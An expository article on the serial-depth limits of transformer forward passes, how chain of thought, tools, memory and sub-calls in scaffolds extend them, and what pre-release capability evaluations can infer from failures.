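# Limits of a Single Forward Pass, Scaffolding, and the Evaluation of AI Capabilities Before Release

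## What one pass through a model can do and what scaffolding adds

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Almost all current models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer runs its input through a fixed stack of layers to produce a single token, and one such run is called a *forward pass*. A forward pass does an enormous amount of arithmetic but can do only a limited number of steps in sequence, and some tasks need more. Engineers work around this limit with a *scaffold* (some call it a harness), which is software that calls the model many times and supplies it with notes, tools or storage. A model together with a scaffold that lets it act over many steps is called an *agent*.

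This complicates safety testing, because developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities before release, while outsiders keep building scaffolds long afterwards. A model that fails a test in March may pass it in September with a better scaffold, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

### From input to one token

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through its layers in order. In each layer, attention lets each position draw information from earlier positions, weighted by relevance, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding program picks one. The program appends that token to the input and runs all the layers again. *On the Expressive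 Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes this process.

Each layer processes all positions at once, so a long input gets a great deal of computation. But layer 12 needs the output of layer 11, and the number of layers is the same for every question. If each step of a calculation depends on the result of the previous step, the whole chain has to fit within that number of layers to be completed in a single pass. Results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through a generated token.

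In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper limits on the serial computation in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They counted simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, along the longest chain in which each operation depends on the result of the one before. The chain has at most 4,490 operations in the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 in the one with 27 billion, so the limit is less than three times as high for a model with 27 times the parameters.

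Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for standard transformers, using a slightly different set of basic operations:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the length of each vector and S the number of tokens in the input. For a model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and an input of 262,144 tokens, the total is 60 × (52 + 18 + 17), or 5,220 operations. Doubling the input length adds only 60 operations, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

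The word "fixed" needs qualifying, because in a *looped* transformer part of the stack runs several times before the model produces a token. OpenAI used this method in a portion of its Astra model, according to Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (2026). Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist has said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A bounded chain of computation can still be powerful. In Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head".

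A real model has a *context window*, the largest amount of text it can read at once, although in theory the input can grow without limit. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. The task, the model's own notes and everything its tools return must all fit in that window.

### Five cups

Five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and a list of instructions reorders them. Suppose the list has three steps: swap the second and fourth cups, move the last cup to the front, then swap the first and third cups. What is the final order?

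Suppose the model has to answer immediately, so its first token must be the letter of the front cup and it has one forward pass to find it. We can work out the answer by hand by tracing that cup backwards. It was third before the last instruction, second before the middle instruction moved it one place to the right, and fourth before the opening swap, so the answer begins with D. This takes three look-ups, each dependent on the one before, and the model must complete them all within its layers before it outputs a letter. Thirty instructions would require thirty look-ups, but the model would still have the same number of layers.

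(There is a quicker route. The layers could merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so get through thirty instructions in five rounds. But the rounds still increase with the list and the layers do not, and theorists have proved, on a standard assumption, that no fixed stack copes with lists of every length.)

Now let the model write one line per instruction:

| Instruction | Line written |
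|---|---|
| Starting order | A B C D E |
| Swap the second and the fourth | A D C B E |
| Move the last to the front | E A D C B |
| Swap the first and the third | D A E C B |

Each line needs only the line above it and one instruction. Thirty instructions take thirty lines, and the thirtieth involves no more composition than the first. This intermediate text is called a *chain of thought*. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), writing a result down and reading it back resets its depth to zero, so the next pass can start from it with the full stack of layers available. The content of the text matters too. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote a row of dots instead of its working did no better than when it answered directly.

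Researchers like this puzzle because, with five or more objects, any other problem in a broad family of state-tracking tasks can be translated into it, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains. Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to say where one of five items ends up. The models solved the task when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps their accuracy mostly stayed near 20 percent, the same as guessing. Some of the models that had to answer directly received the intermediate orders as extra training labels and still failed, so richer training data alone does not explain the benefit of writing. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a transformer trained on lists drawn from twelve fixed reorderings could handle lists of up to six reorderings in one pass, but was at chance on lists of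 twelve or more, even after eight times the usual training.

A full-sized general model can do much worse. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave a 27-billion-parameter model lists of just two reorderings. Without visible reasoning, the model got 3 of 100 right, and it typically copied out the latest instruction as if it were the answer. With intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100. The theorem is very unlikely to explain the errors, because a transformer trained on the task can compose six reorderings in a single pass, so two should fit easily into a model of this size. Lee also warns that a bound for arbitrarily long inputs does not establish the cause of errors on short ones. More likely, the model had never learned to do the composition without writing out the steps. Written steps can overcome both a single-pass limit and this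 gap in learning, so an evaluator cannot tell from the score alone which one the model had.

### The parts of a scaffold

AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, defines scaffolding as code built around a model to augment its abilities. The definition excludes anything that alters the model's internals, such as *fine-tuning* (further training on chosen examples). Lists of components differ. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats a loop of reasoning, acting and observing as essential, along with some way of managing the context, and counts several other parts as optional. To understand how each part bears on the limits described above, it helps to know which resource it adds.

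Writing out its reasoning lets a model take more sequential steps, as with the cups. Current reasoning models do this without prompting, so the scaffold often needs to do little more than leave enough space. The reasoning can be long. When Lee gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a document in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times, the model typically wrote about 27,700 tokens of reasoning before it answered.

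Tools add exact computation. The model writes a command, the scaffold recognises and runs it, and the output goes into the input of the next pass. A dozen lines of code can shuffle five cups a million times without error, and the model only has to write the code or fill in its input list. Tools also give the model information it can't get by reasoning, such as the contents of a file or the result of a test.

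With external memory, a scaffold can save notes or files outside the context window and retrieve the relevant ones later, so a task can continue after its history has outgrown the window. This depends on choosing the right material to retrieve, because a poor choice leaves the model without information it needs.

Decomposition into sub-calls splits a task among several model calls, each with a fresh context window. This also adds storage, since no single call has to hold everything, and sequential steps wherever one call builds on the result of another. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the long prompt stays outside the model, which writes code to inspect it and calls itself on the pieces. Their system handled inputs more than ten times the size of the context window. Decomposition also requires extra coordination and communication between the parts, as *Beyond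 the Model* (2026) observes of software agents.

Repeated sampling adds more attempts, which can turn out differently because the program usually picks each token with some randomness. If one attempt in five succeeds and the attempts are independent, ten attempts include at least one success about 89 percent of the time. This helps only where something can recognise the success. Code that passes its tests is easy to spot, but checking a proposed order of cups takes about as much work as finding it.

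Real scaffolds combine these parts. For the room-swap documents, Lee built one that cuts the text into chunks of 50 lines, has the model list the swaps in each chunk in a separate call, and uses an ordinary program to apply them in order. Of ten models reasoning alone, three solved all five documents of 1,000 swaps. All seven models that Lee ran both with and without the scaffold solved all five with it. But because the sentences all had the same form, a simple text-matching rule could replace the language model and still solve every document. A perfect score for the combination can therefore be very weak evidence of what the model itself can do.

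### Testing before release

A *pre-deployment evaluation* measures what a model can do before its developer releases it, to inform the decision to release and the choice of safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models' ability to find flaws in software, plan laboratory work in chemistry and biology, and copy themselves to other machines, among other things. Developers compare such results with a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which their policy calls for added safeguards or restraint.

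*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes two cases from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a long simulated cyberattack, known as TLO, in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" based on its evaluation results as a whole, and this classification brought safeguards and a programme of restricted access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, with a *token budget* (the total text an agent may read and write in one attempt) of 100 million. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so no threshold required any measures the company took with the model. Ten attempts is a small sample, and even at a success rate of 2 in 10, an attacker who needs only one success would probably get it in ten independent tries.

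A success is stronger evidence about a model's capability than a failure. A success shows that the model can do the task with that scaffold and budget, while a failure shows only that it did not do so under those conditions. The cause may be the model or the *elicitation*, which is the evaluator's effort to draw out its best performance through prompting, scaffolding, fine-tuning or larger budgets. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies, treats a capability claim that does not report the elicitation as a claim about the testing configuration only.

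Evaluators know that tests can miss some of what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities among the elements that developers' policies share. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* compares the benefit of good elicitation to that of a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Even so, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its tests may generally underestimate the ceiling of models' capabilities.

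METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried to sort failures by how an evaluator should respond. METR (2024) calls some failures spurious, such as when a bug cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or the agent submits its answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. A small fix removes these failures on nearly any task, so the evaluator should make the fix or count the run as a success. Other failures look real, such as muddled reasoning about a technical concept. METR also notes that a fix for one kind of task can hurt performance on another.

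METR classifies a failure at mental arithmetic as real where the task leaves no alternative, and as a trade-off where the agent could have written code but did not. This classification therefore does not fully separate the model's limits from the effects of the task and scaffolding. METR acknowledges that a "real" failure may come from scaffolding that was not sophisticated enough. It describes its recommendations as informed guesses that it had not tested.

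*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer's rule that the effort put into testing a model should depend on the resources of the people who might misuse it. The review approves of this link but says the developer should specify what those resources are. The omission matters because a test that matches the efforts of a lone amateur gives little assurance about what a well-funded team could do.

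A few lines of text are known to fix a failure with the cups, but nobody can be sure beforehand which missing tool or better system of notes, if any, would make a failed simulated cyberattack succeed. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Evaluators cannot try every possible scaffold before a release decision, so they need to answer the narrower question of what they may conclude from a failure that scaffolding might remove.

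## The view that limits on transformers also bind agents

On one view, an evaluator can treat some failures as final. Everything an agent does, from choosing a tool to judging its own results, comes from forward passes, and theorems show that a forward pass cannot carry out certain computations. If those limits also apply to agents, no scaffold built after release can overcome them. The theorems are solid and cover tasks people care about, such as working out what a program does without running it, but it is harder to draw a conclusion about agents from them.

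### Attention as counting

Researchers often describe parallel computation with *circuits*, networks of gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A *majority gate* outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The class *TC0* contains every problem that circuits with majority gates can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, with a size that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

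Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC0. "Limited precision" means that for an input of n tokens, the model stores each number in at most c log n bits, where c is a constant. A number of that size can record a position in the input but can't store the whole input.

The proof builds a circuit that does the transformer's work layer by layer. Attention compares each position with the others, and all these comparisons can happen at once. A comparison depends on only a few short strings of bits, so the number of possible cases grows only as a power of n, and a circuit three gates deep can store the answer to every case. The layer then adds up n weighted vectors. Adding many short numbers is a kind of counting, and majority gates can do it at a fixed depth. The feed-forward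 network also works on short numbers, so another table of cases takes care of it. For a transformer with d layers, this gives

circuit depth = 3 + (9 + 2s) × d

where s is the depth of the circuit that does the adding. The length of the input does not appear in the formula.

Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved that the same bound holds for much more precise numbers, as long as their length in bits grows no faster than a power of the input length. A looped transformer also stays within the bound if the number of rounds has a fixed maximum, because rerunning layers only increases d.

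Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit comes from the same parallelism that makes transformers fast to train. Each layer handles all positions at once, and any equally parallel design will probably have a similar limit. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) found in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that state-space models, a rival design that appears to carry a running state along the text, also stay within TC0. The recurrent network, an older design, does update its state one token at a time. In the paper's experiments, a single-layer recurrent network learned to compose reorderings of five objects, while transformers and state-space models with a fixed number of layers did not.

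### Cups, graphs and unproved assumptions

The five-cups task from the previous section is a standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC0. It belongs to *NC1*, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Merging instructions in pairs works this way, and handles 1,000 of them in ten rounds. The task is also *complete* for NC1, which means that every other problem in the class translates into it. So if a transformer could follow the cups through lists of every length in one pass, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, but most complexity theorists believe they are different.

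More natural tasks contain the same puzzle, including tracking a chess board, evaluating code, and keeping track of who has what in a long story. Merrill and colleagues translated the puzzle into chess by finding, for each reordering of five pieces, a fixed series of moves that produces that order. A model that could always work out the final board from a list of start and target squares could therefore solve the cups as well.

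Another example is *graph connectivity*, the task of deciding whether a path joins two given points, given a list of links between points. This problem is complete for *L*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. *Let Me Think!* (2025) states the usual assumption that TC0 does not contain all of L. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes a separate conjecture with a similar implication. The conjecture is that machines working in parallel, each with limited memory, need more rounds of communication to solve connectivity as the graph grows.

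| Task | Out of reach for a fixed stack of layers, if |
|---|---|
| Following five objects through any list of swaps | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Deciding whether a path joins two points | TC0 does not contain L |
| Deciding whether one-step rules lead from a premise to a conclusion | L ≠ NL (with little memory, lucky guesses add power) |
| Solving a system of linear equations | TC0 ≠ P (P holds the problems solvable in polynomial time) |

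Nobody has proved any of these assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it is still unknown whether TC0 equals P. Few theorists expect the two to be equal, and an evaluator would risk little by taking the assumptions as true.

Input length is a bigger problem for the view. The theorem implies that a given transformer must fail once inputs are long enough, but Merrill and Sabharwal warn that it may easily solve the same problems when they are short. They later showed, in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), that some transformer with d layers can decide connectivity for every graph with up to 2^((d−20)/2) points. For 60 layers that is 2^20, or about a million points. Even a sparse graph of that size would take millions of tokens to write down, far more than fit in a context window of 256,000 tokens.

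That result has limitations too. The transformer in the proof includes attention heads that read the whole input, whereas the heads in an ordinary language model read only the current and earlier tokens. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites studies in which leading models of the time were almost perfect on small graphs, but transformers had more difficulty learning the task as the graphs grew. A failure on connectivity at realistic graph sizes is therefore more likely due to what the model learned than to a limit set by its depth.

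### Composing facts

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, looked for a limit closer to everyday use and chose *function composition*, which means using the result of one look-up as the input to another. For example, if a prompt says who Frédéric Chopin's father was and when that man was born, the model has to combine the two facts to say when Chopin's father was born.

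Their proof uses an example with three people. Grace has a list that gives the mother of each of n people. Faye has a list that gives the profession of each mother. Xavier must name the profession of John's mother, using only what the other two send him. Grace can send just the name of John's mother. But Faye can't hear Grace, so she doesn't know which mother matters and has to send her whole list, which takes about n log₂ n bits. In a single attention layer, the part of the prompt that holds Faye's list can pass only H(d + 1)p bits to the position that must answer, where H is the number of attention heads, d is the length of the vector each head produces, and p is the number of bits per number. When n log₂ n is larger than this, the layer must get some questions wrong.

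A layer with 32 heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 16 bits per number can pass on 66,048 bits, so the limit starts to apply at about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people and random lists, the theorem's formula gives an error rate of at least 17 percent.

Peng and colleagues say that this proof breaks down with more than one layer, and real models have dozens. They also prove that a single layer with chain of thought needs more written steps as the chain of look-ups grows. The number of steps in the theorem is only proportional to the number of look-ups, just as the cups need one line per instruction. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out reasoning models solving longer chains by writing more steps.

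For models with many layers, Peng and colleagues use a different argument, based on memory. A computer can work out any one number inside a transformer by recomputing what it depends on instead of storing whole layers, so it needs working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt length. A single pass therefore cannot solve problems that need more memory than this. On the usual assumptions in complexity theory, these problems include following a chain of derivations and evaluating a logical circuit. Peng and colleagues call such results "mere warnings" because they apply only beyond some unknown input size.

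Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, removed the unproved assumptions. In their task, the model must apply L functions in a row, but the prompt lists them in reverse order, followed by the starting value. Because each token can attend only to earlier ones, the model processes the functions without access to the starting value, which determines which entries matter. They proved that no transformer with L layers can do this on long enough prompts unless its layers are very wide.

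The theorem applies only to prompts long enough that H × d × p is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is the length of the prompt. For two layers of the size above, n would have to be at least 2^4096, a number with more than 1,200 digits and far beyond the length of any real prompt. A small model can also solve the task with one more layer, or with a single layer if it can write L steps of chain of thought. The theorem establishes that depth limits composition in principle, without relying on any conjecture, and the same paper proves that writing out steps removes the limit.

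### Sikka and Sikka on agents

None of these theorems covers agents. Merrill and Sabharwal say that a model which reads back its own output falls outside their formal setup. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue explicitly that the limits on transformers also apply to agents. Vishal Sikka is a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and Varin Sikka is his son. Their paper became widely known after Wired featured it. Landymore, in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, describes the limit they claim as a hard ceiling on what agents will ever do.

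The argument begins with the amount of computation in a forward pass. For a prompt of N tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers, attention takes about N² × d operations. The count depends on the prompt's length, not on the question's difficulty. In tests, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, performed 109,243,372,873 operations on each 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was a question about renewable energy or an equation.

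Sikka and Sikka next appeal to the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. It states that with sufficiently more time, a computer can solve some problems that it cannot solve with less. They conclude that the model cannot do a task that needs more than N² × d operations, and that it "will unavoidably hallucinate" if a prompt contains one. Their examples include listing every string of a given length and multiplying large matrices.

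They argue that the conclusion also applies to agents, because an agent uses a language model to carry out its tasks and so has the same limits. In their view, having a second agent check the first does not help, because the checker has those limits too and checking a solution can be at least as hard as finding it. For example, if an agent claims to have found the shortest route through 20 cities, a checker that compares all the alternatives would have to go through roughly 10^17 routes.

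Sikka and Sikka think a reasoning model cannot get around this limit by writing more tokens, for two reasons. Each pass still has the same limited complexity, and a single step of the reasoning may need more than that. The budget for reasoning tokens is also far smaller than many complex tasks would require.

### Where the argument fails

The bound applies to each token, so writing T tokens multiplies the total work by about T, and T can grow with the problem. The limit on each pass matters only if some step is too big for one pass and the model can't split it into smaller ones. Sikka and Sikka don't show that this holds for their examples. Their argument about budgets is stronger, but it depends on quantities that keep changing, as Mythos Preview's budget of 100 million tokens shows.

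The number of operations is also the wrong thing to count, because a pass has plenty of them. It is limited in how many steps it can take in sequence, and the TC0 theorem is about that limit. In the matrix example, two n × n matrices have 2n² entries, so the prompt that lists them has a length N of at least 2n² tokens. N² is then at least 4n⁴, which is already more than the n³ steps that ordinary matrix multiplication takes, so by Sikka and Sikka's formula the model has enough operations for the task.

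The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems need more time, but it does not show that any particular problem is one of them.

An agent can also hand the calculation to a program, and N² × d doesn't limit how long the program runs. For the 20 cities, a textbook method called dynamic programming finds the shortest route in about 400 million steps (20² × 2^20), which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Like a person, the agent only has to write or find the program, not compare 10^17 routes itself.

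Some of the examples are tasks that no computer could finish, so they don't show a limit specific to language models. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 symbols when each symbol can take two values, and a machine that printed a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years. The exact number of such strings is 2^100, which takes a few tokens to write, although Sikka and Sikka say that a model can't correctly state it either.

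Near the end, they concede that their results concern individual models and that "multiple LLMs working together can obviously achieve higher abilities". This is hard to reconcile with the claim about agents that check other agents, since an agent and its checker are two models working together. A narrower claim does hold, that a checker has the same single-pass limits as the model it checks if it must give its verdict at once, with no tools and no room to write. Adding such a checker to a scaffold gives little protection against errors that come from those limits.

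In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) list all possible language models and all possible inputs. They define the correct answer to the first input as something other than the first model's output, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's output, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one answer wrong. Scaffolding can't escape this argument, because a model that corrects another model is also on the list. They add Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Both results apply to agents with any tools, but they apply equally to spreadsheets and chess engines. An evaluator can't use the argument to predict whether an agent will manage a particular cyberattack, because its questions are constructed specifically so that each model gets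 one wrong.

### A limit that written reasoning does not remove

A recent set of theorems avoids the main weakness in Sikka and Sikka's argument by allowing the model to write as much chain of thought as the task needs. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask whether one fixed transformer can be *Turing complete*, that is, able to carry out any computation given enough time and storage. A released model is fixed in this sense, with one set of weights and a fixed number format, but many earlier positive results allowed the transformer to change with the problem. For example, Kolaitis and Sengupta list a proof that transformers with unlimited chain of thought can simulate any computer, but in that proof the precision of the transformer's numbers grows with the length of the input.

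For such a model the answer is no, and the proof needs only a simple sum, 1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1, in which each further "+ 1" changes the correct answer. The model tracks the distance between tokens with a code made from sines and cosines. Because the computer rounds these numbers, the code starts to repeat as the sum gets longer. The model also computes attention weights by dividing by a total over all positions. In the number format that Qiao and colleagues define, enough repeated terms push this total past the largest number the format allows, and every weight becomes zero.

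Past some length, the model therefore reaches exactly the same internal state for two sums with different answers. It writes the same first token for both. Its state is still the same after that token, so it writes the same second token, and so on. However long the model reasons, the two chains of thought are identical and end in the same answer, which must be wrong for at least one of the sums.

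If the model keeps three decimal places, the proof requires more than a million repetitions for every layer, or at least 60 million for a model with 60 layers. A sum that long doesn't fit in a window of 256,000 tokens. The proof shows only that the model fails by that length. Failure could begin earlier, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it at any length a model can read.

What if the numbers were infinitely precise? Here Qiao and colleagues use a *sensitivity bound*, a limit on how far the output can move when one earlier token changes:

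change in output ≤ C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

In this formula, n is the length of the input, L is the number of layers, and C is a constant that depends on the model. Attention weights add up to one and are computed from scores that stay within a fixed range, so no position's weight can exceed a constant multiple of 1/n. Each layer after the first can multiply the effect of a changed token by at most ln n. As the input gets longer, n eventually outgrows these factors, so changing a single token makes almost no difference to the output.

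In arithmetic, changing a single digit can change the whole answer, so a model that must score its chosen token above the runner-up by some fixed margin will fail on long enough inputs, even with infinite precision. Qiao and colleagues also prove a version without the margin. If training leaves the weights continuously distributed, and the number of permitted ways to write out the reasoning grows slowly enough with the input, then training has probability zero of producing a transformer that is right on all inputs. It is still unknown whether an infinitely precise transformer can be Turing complete without such conditions.

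The bound depends heavily on depth. With two layers and 256,000 tokens, (ln n)^(L−1)/n is about 0.00005, so the effect of a changed token could easily be lost if C is modest. With 60 layers, the expression rises until n reaches about 4 × 10^25 and doesn't fall below 1 until around 10^150, so the bound rules out nothing for a deep model reading a prompt of realistic length.

The negative theorems concern inputs of unbounded length. As Qiao and colleagues note, earlier work had shown that for any given computation and maximum input length, some transformer with chain of thought can reproduce the computation on every input up to that length. The tasks in a safety evaluation all have a maximum length. Qiao and colleagues also prove that an agent with external memory and simple tools is Turing complete, so the negative theorems do not carry over to agents.

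Their small experiment also shows that models fail on problems far smaller than those in the proof. They gave models 1,300 arithmetic expressions, each with at most 30 operators. GLM4.5-air got 352 of them wrong when it could write out its reasoning but had to answer in a single response. When it worked as an agent, solving one operation at a time and storing the result outside the model, it got 216 wrong. An expression with 30 operators is millions of times shorter than the sums in the proof, so an evaluator would be wrong to attribute the 352 errors to the theorem.

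## The view that scratchpads, tools and memory remove the limits

The opposite view is that a scaffold can supply whatever a forward pass lacks, so theorems about transformers do not limit what agents can do. Some theorems support this view by proving that a model can solve far harder problems once it can write down steps, store results or pass parts of a task to fresh copies of itself. But each proof covers one kind of addition, and some additions that work in theory require far more resources than a realistic budget allows.

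### Written steps

Every token that a model writes before its answer gives it one more forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of n tokens:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Nothing outside L, which probably rules out finding a path along one-way links |
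| About n | Everything a finite automaton can do, including the five cups |
| About n² | Finding a path along one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A *finite automaton* is a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For the cups, each of the 120 possible orders is a state. In the proof, each written token names the automaton's current state. To produce the next token, attention fetches the next instruction, and the feed-forward network looks up the new state in a table.

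Fetching the right instruction is the difficult part. The model has to count the states it has written so far, but attention computes averages, so the count is a fraction whose denominator changes with each position. Merrill and Sabharwal cancel the denominator with the layer's normalisation step, which rescales vectors to a standard length, so that two positions with the same count match exactly.

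The same method works for a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which also has a tape of squares that it can read and overwrite. Each token records only the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move, because copying out the whole tape at every step would take too many tokens. The model adds up the moves to find the machine's current square, then uses attention to find the last token that recorded a write to that square. If the machine wrote to square 7 at steps 12 and 40 and returns at step 90, attention picks out step 40. A model can therefore carry out t steps of any Turing machine by writing t tokens.

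There is also a limit in the other direction. An ordinary computer can reproduce a transformer that writes t tokens in roughly n² + t² steps, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Together the two results give

problems solvable in t steps ⊆ problems solvable with t written tokens ⊆ problems solvable in about n² + t² steps

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If t is a power of n, then so is n² + t², which is why the last row of the table is exactly P.

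Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits. A transformer that writes T tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates, with each token giving the output of one gate. The code for a token's position specifies which kind of gate comes next and which earlier values feed into it. For example, a circuit might output 1 when its first input is 0 and its second is 1. Given those inputs, the model writes 1 for "not the first input", then 1 for "that and the second input". Because the position codes contain the circuit's layout, the theorem allows a different model for each input length.

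Li and colleagues proved that a very short chain, of about log n written steps, adds nothing to a single pass if the model uses a simple number format without exponents. Twenty yes-or-no tokens can form only about a million chains, so a parallel circuit can try them all at once and keep the consistent one.

The number of tokens a model must write to work through a calculation depends on the total number of operations, even when many of them could run at the same time. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares this with looped transformers, where the number of loops depends only on the longest chain of dependent operations. A calculation with 1,000 operations arranged in ten layers takes about 1,000 written tokens but only about ten loops, although the looped model has to be much larger.

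For some problems, the number of tokens a model must write grows quickly with the size of the input. If finding a path through a network described in n tokens takes n² steps, a 10,000-token description could require 100 million written tokens. All of them must fit in the model's context window, and a network described in about 500 tokens would already fill a window of 256,000. Merrill and Sabharwal think fewer steps may be enough, but nobody has proved it.

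The proofs also use somewhat idealised transformers, with a modified normalisation step and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. They show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a model may not learn them. Li and colleagues' experiments are somewhat reassuring on this point. In one task, small transformers had to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping the remainder after division by a prime. A one-layer transformer learned to do this when it wrote out the steps.

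### When the window is full

These theorems assume that the model can look back at everything it has written. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that this assumption describes a family of ever larger models, since any released model has a fixed context window. They say the power of a system built on a released model depends heavily on what the scaffold does when the window fills up.

Many coding agents replace older text with a summary. Cui and colleagues proved that a system of this kind has only a constant amount of working memory, however long it runs. That is enough to track the order of five cups through any number of moves, because the summary only needs to contain the current order. But it isn't enough to check whether the second half of a document repeats the first half word for word, because no summary of fixed length can preserve an arbitrarily long first half.

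Another method treats the text as a queue. The model reads the front of the queue and adds a token at the back, and then the scaffold drops the first token. The working memory is proportional to the length of the input, so this system could compare the two halves. For tasks that need more memory than this, a scaffold needs storage that can grow during the task.

### Memory in a loop

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, demonstrated the effect of such storage with an existing model. A model with a bounded window that always gives the same output for the same input is equivalent to a finite automaton. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to a dictionary that stores values under names, and ran the two in a loop:

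1. The scaffold fetches the current prompt from the dictionary and fills in any stored values that the prompt mentions.
2. The model responds to the prompt.
3. The scaffold finds the new values in the response and saves them, including the name of the next prompt.
4. The loop starts again, unless the next prompt is "halt".

The prompts made the model imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, which can run any program. For example, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, it writes 0, moves right and switches to state B. If it reads a 1, it writes 1, moves right and stays in A. There are only 30 combinations of state and symbol, so Schuurmans could establish that the whole system works by checking the model's responses to a finite list of prompts. The model needed no further training.

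The model contributes only a table with 30 entries here, and the universal power comes from the loop and the unlimited storage. Schuurmans limited the code between model and memory to simple text matching, because a more capable scaffold could have done the computing by itself. In the extreme case, which Cui and colleagues describe, the scaffold can run Python programs, so the system is Turing complete whatever model it contains. A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), treats even the text matching as a weakness of the earlier result and argues that a language model can be universal without external memory.

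The fact that an agent is Turing complete is therefore almost useless to an evaluator. It is as true of an agent built on a weak model from 2022 as of one built on the best current model, and it doesn't show which tasks either would complete in a reasonable time.

Qiao and colleagues proved their result for an agent that looks more like current products. A transformer called the decision module chooses the next step, and an execution module, which can be the same transformer with a different prompt, carries it out. A memory module holds the work so far, and simple tools move text between the modules. Suppose the task is 2 + 2 × (5 − 1) + 3. The decision module picks the minus sign, a tool fetches "5 − 1", the execution module returns 4, and another tool writes the 4 back into the expression. After four rounds, only the answer, 13, is left.

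This loop avoids the rounding problem that makes a single transformer fail on very long sums. Each calculation involves only one operator and two numbers, and ordinary software stores the growing record exactly in memory. To simulate a Turing machine that runs for t steps, the agent needs at most t + 1 rounds and storage proportional to t plus the length of the input.

In Qiao and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the agent outperformed the single model on long expressions even though its tools did no arithmetic. On expressions with 30 operators, its accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points using Llama3.1-8B, 18 using Qwen3-8B and 35 using GLM4.5-air. On short expressions, it sometimes did no better or did worse, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

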